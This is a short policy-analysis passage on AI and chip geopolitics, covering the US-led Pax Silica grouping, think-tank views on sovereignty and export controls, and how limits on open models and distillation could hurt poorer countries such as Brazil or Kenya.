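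In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Hungarian foreign-policy institute HIIA, traces the idea to the Clean Network of 2020, an American programme to keep Chinese technology out of telephone and data networks. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) doubts that governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to technology that the United States controls. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models gave them a new reason to hesitate.

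Researchers at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) argue that states outside the struggle for global dominance can get AI good enough for their purposes without building frontier models, because open models keep closing the gap within months. This depends on companies failing to protect their best work. If American developers succeed in blocking distillation, and chip controls slow the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models, poorer countries will have fewer cheap alternatives. Measures that Washington aims at Beijing could therefore hurt Brazil or Kenya more than China, which can at least build its own models.
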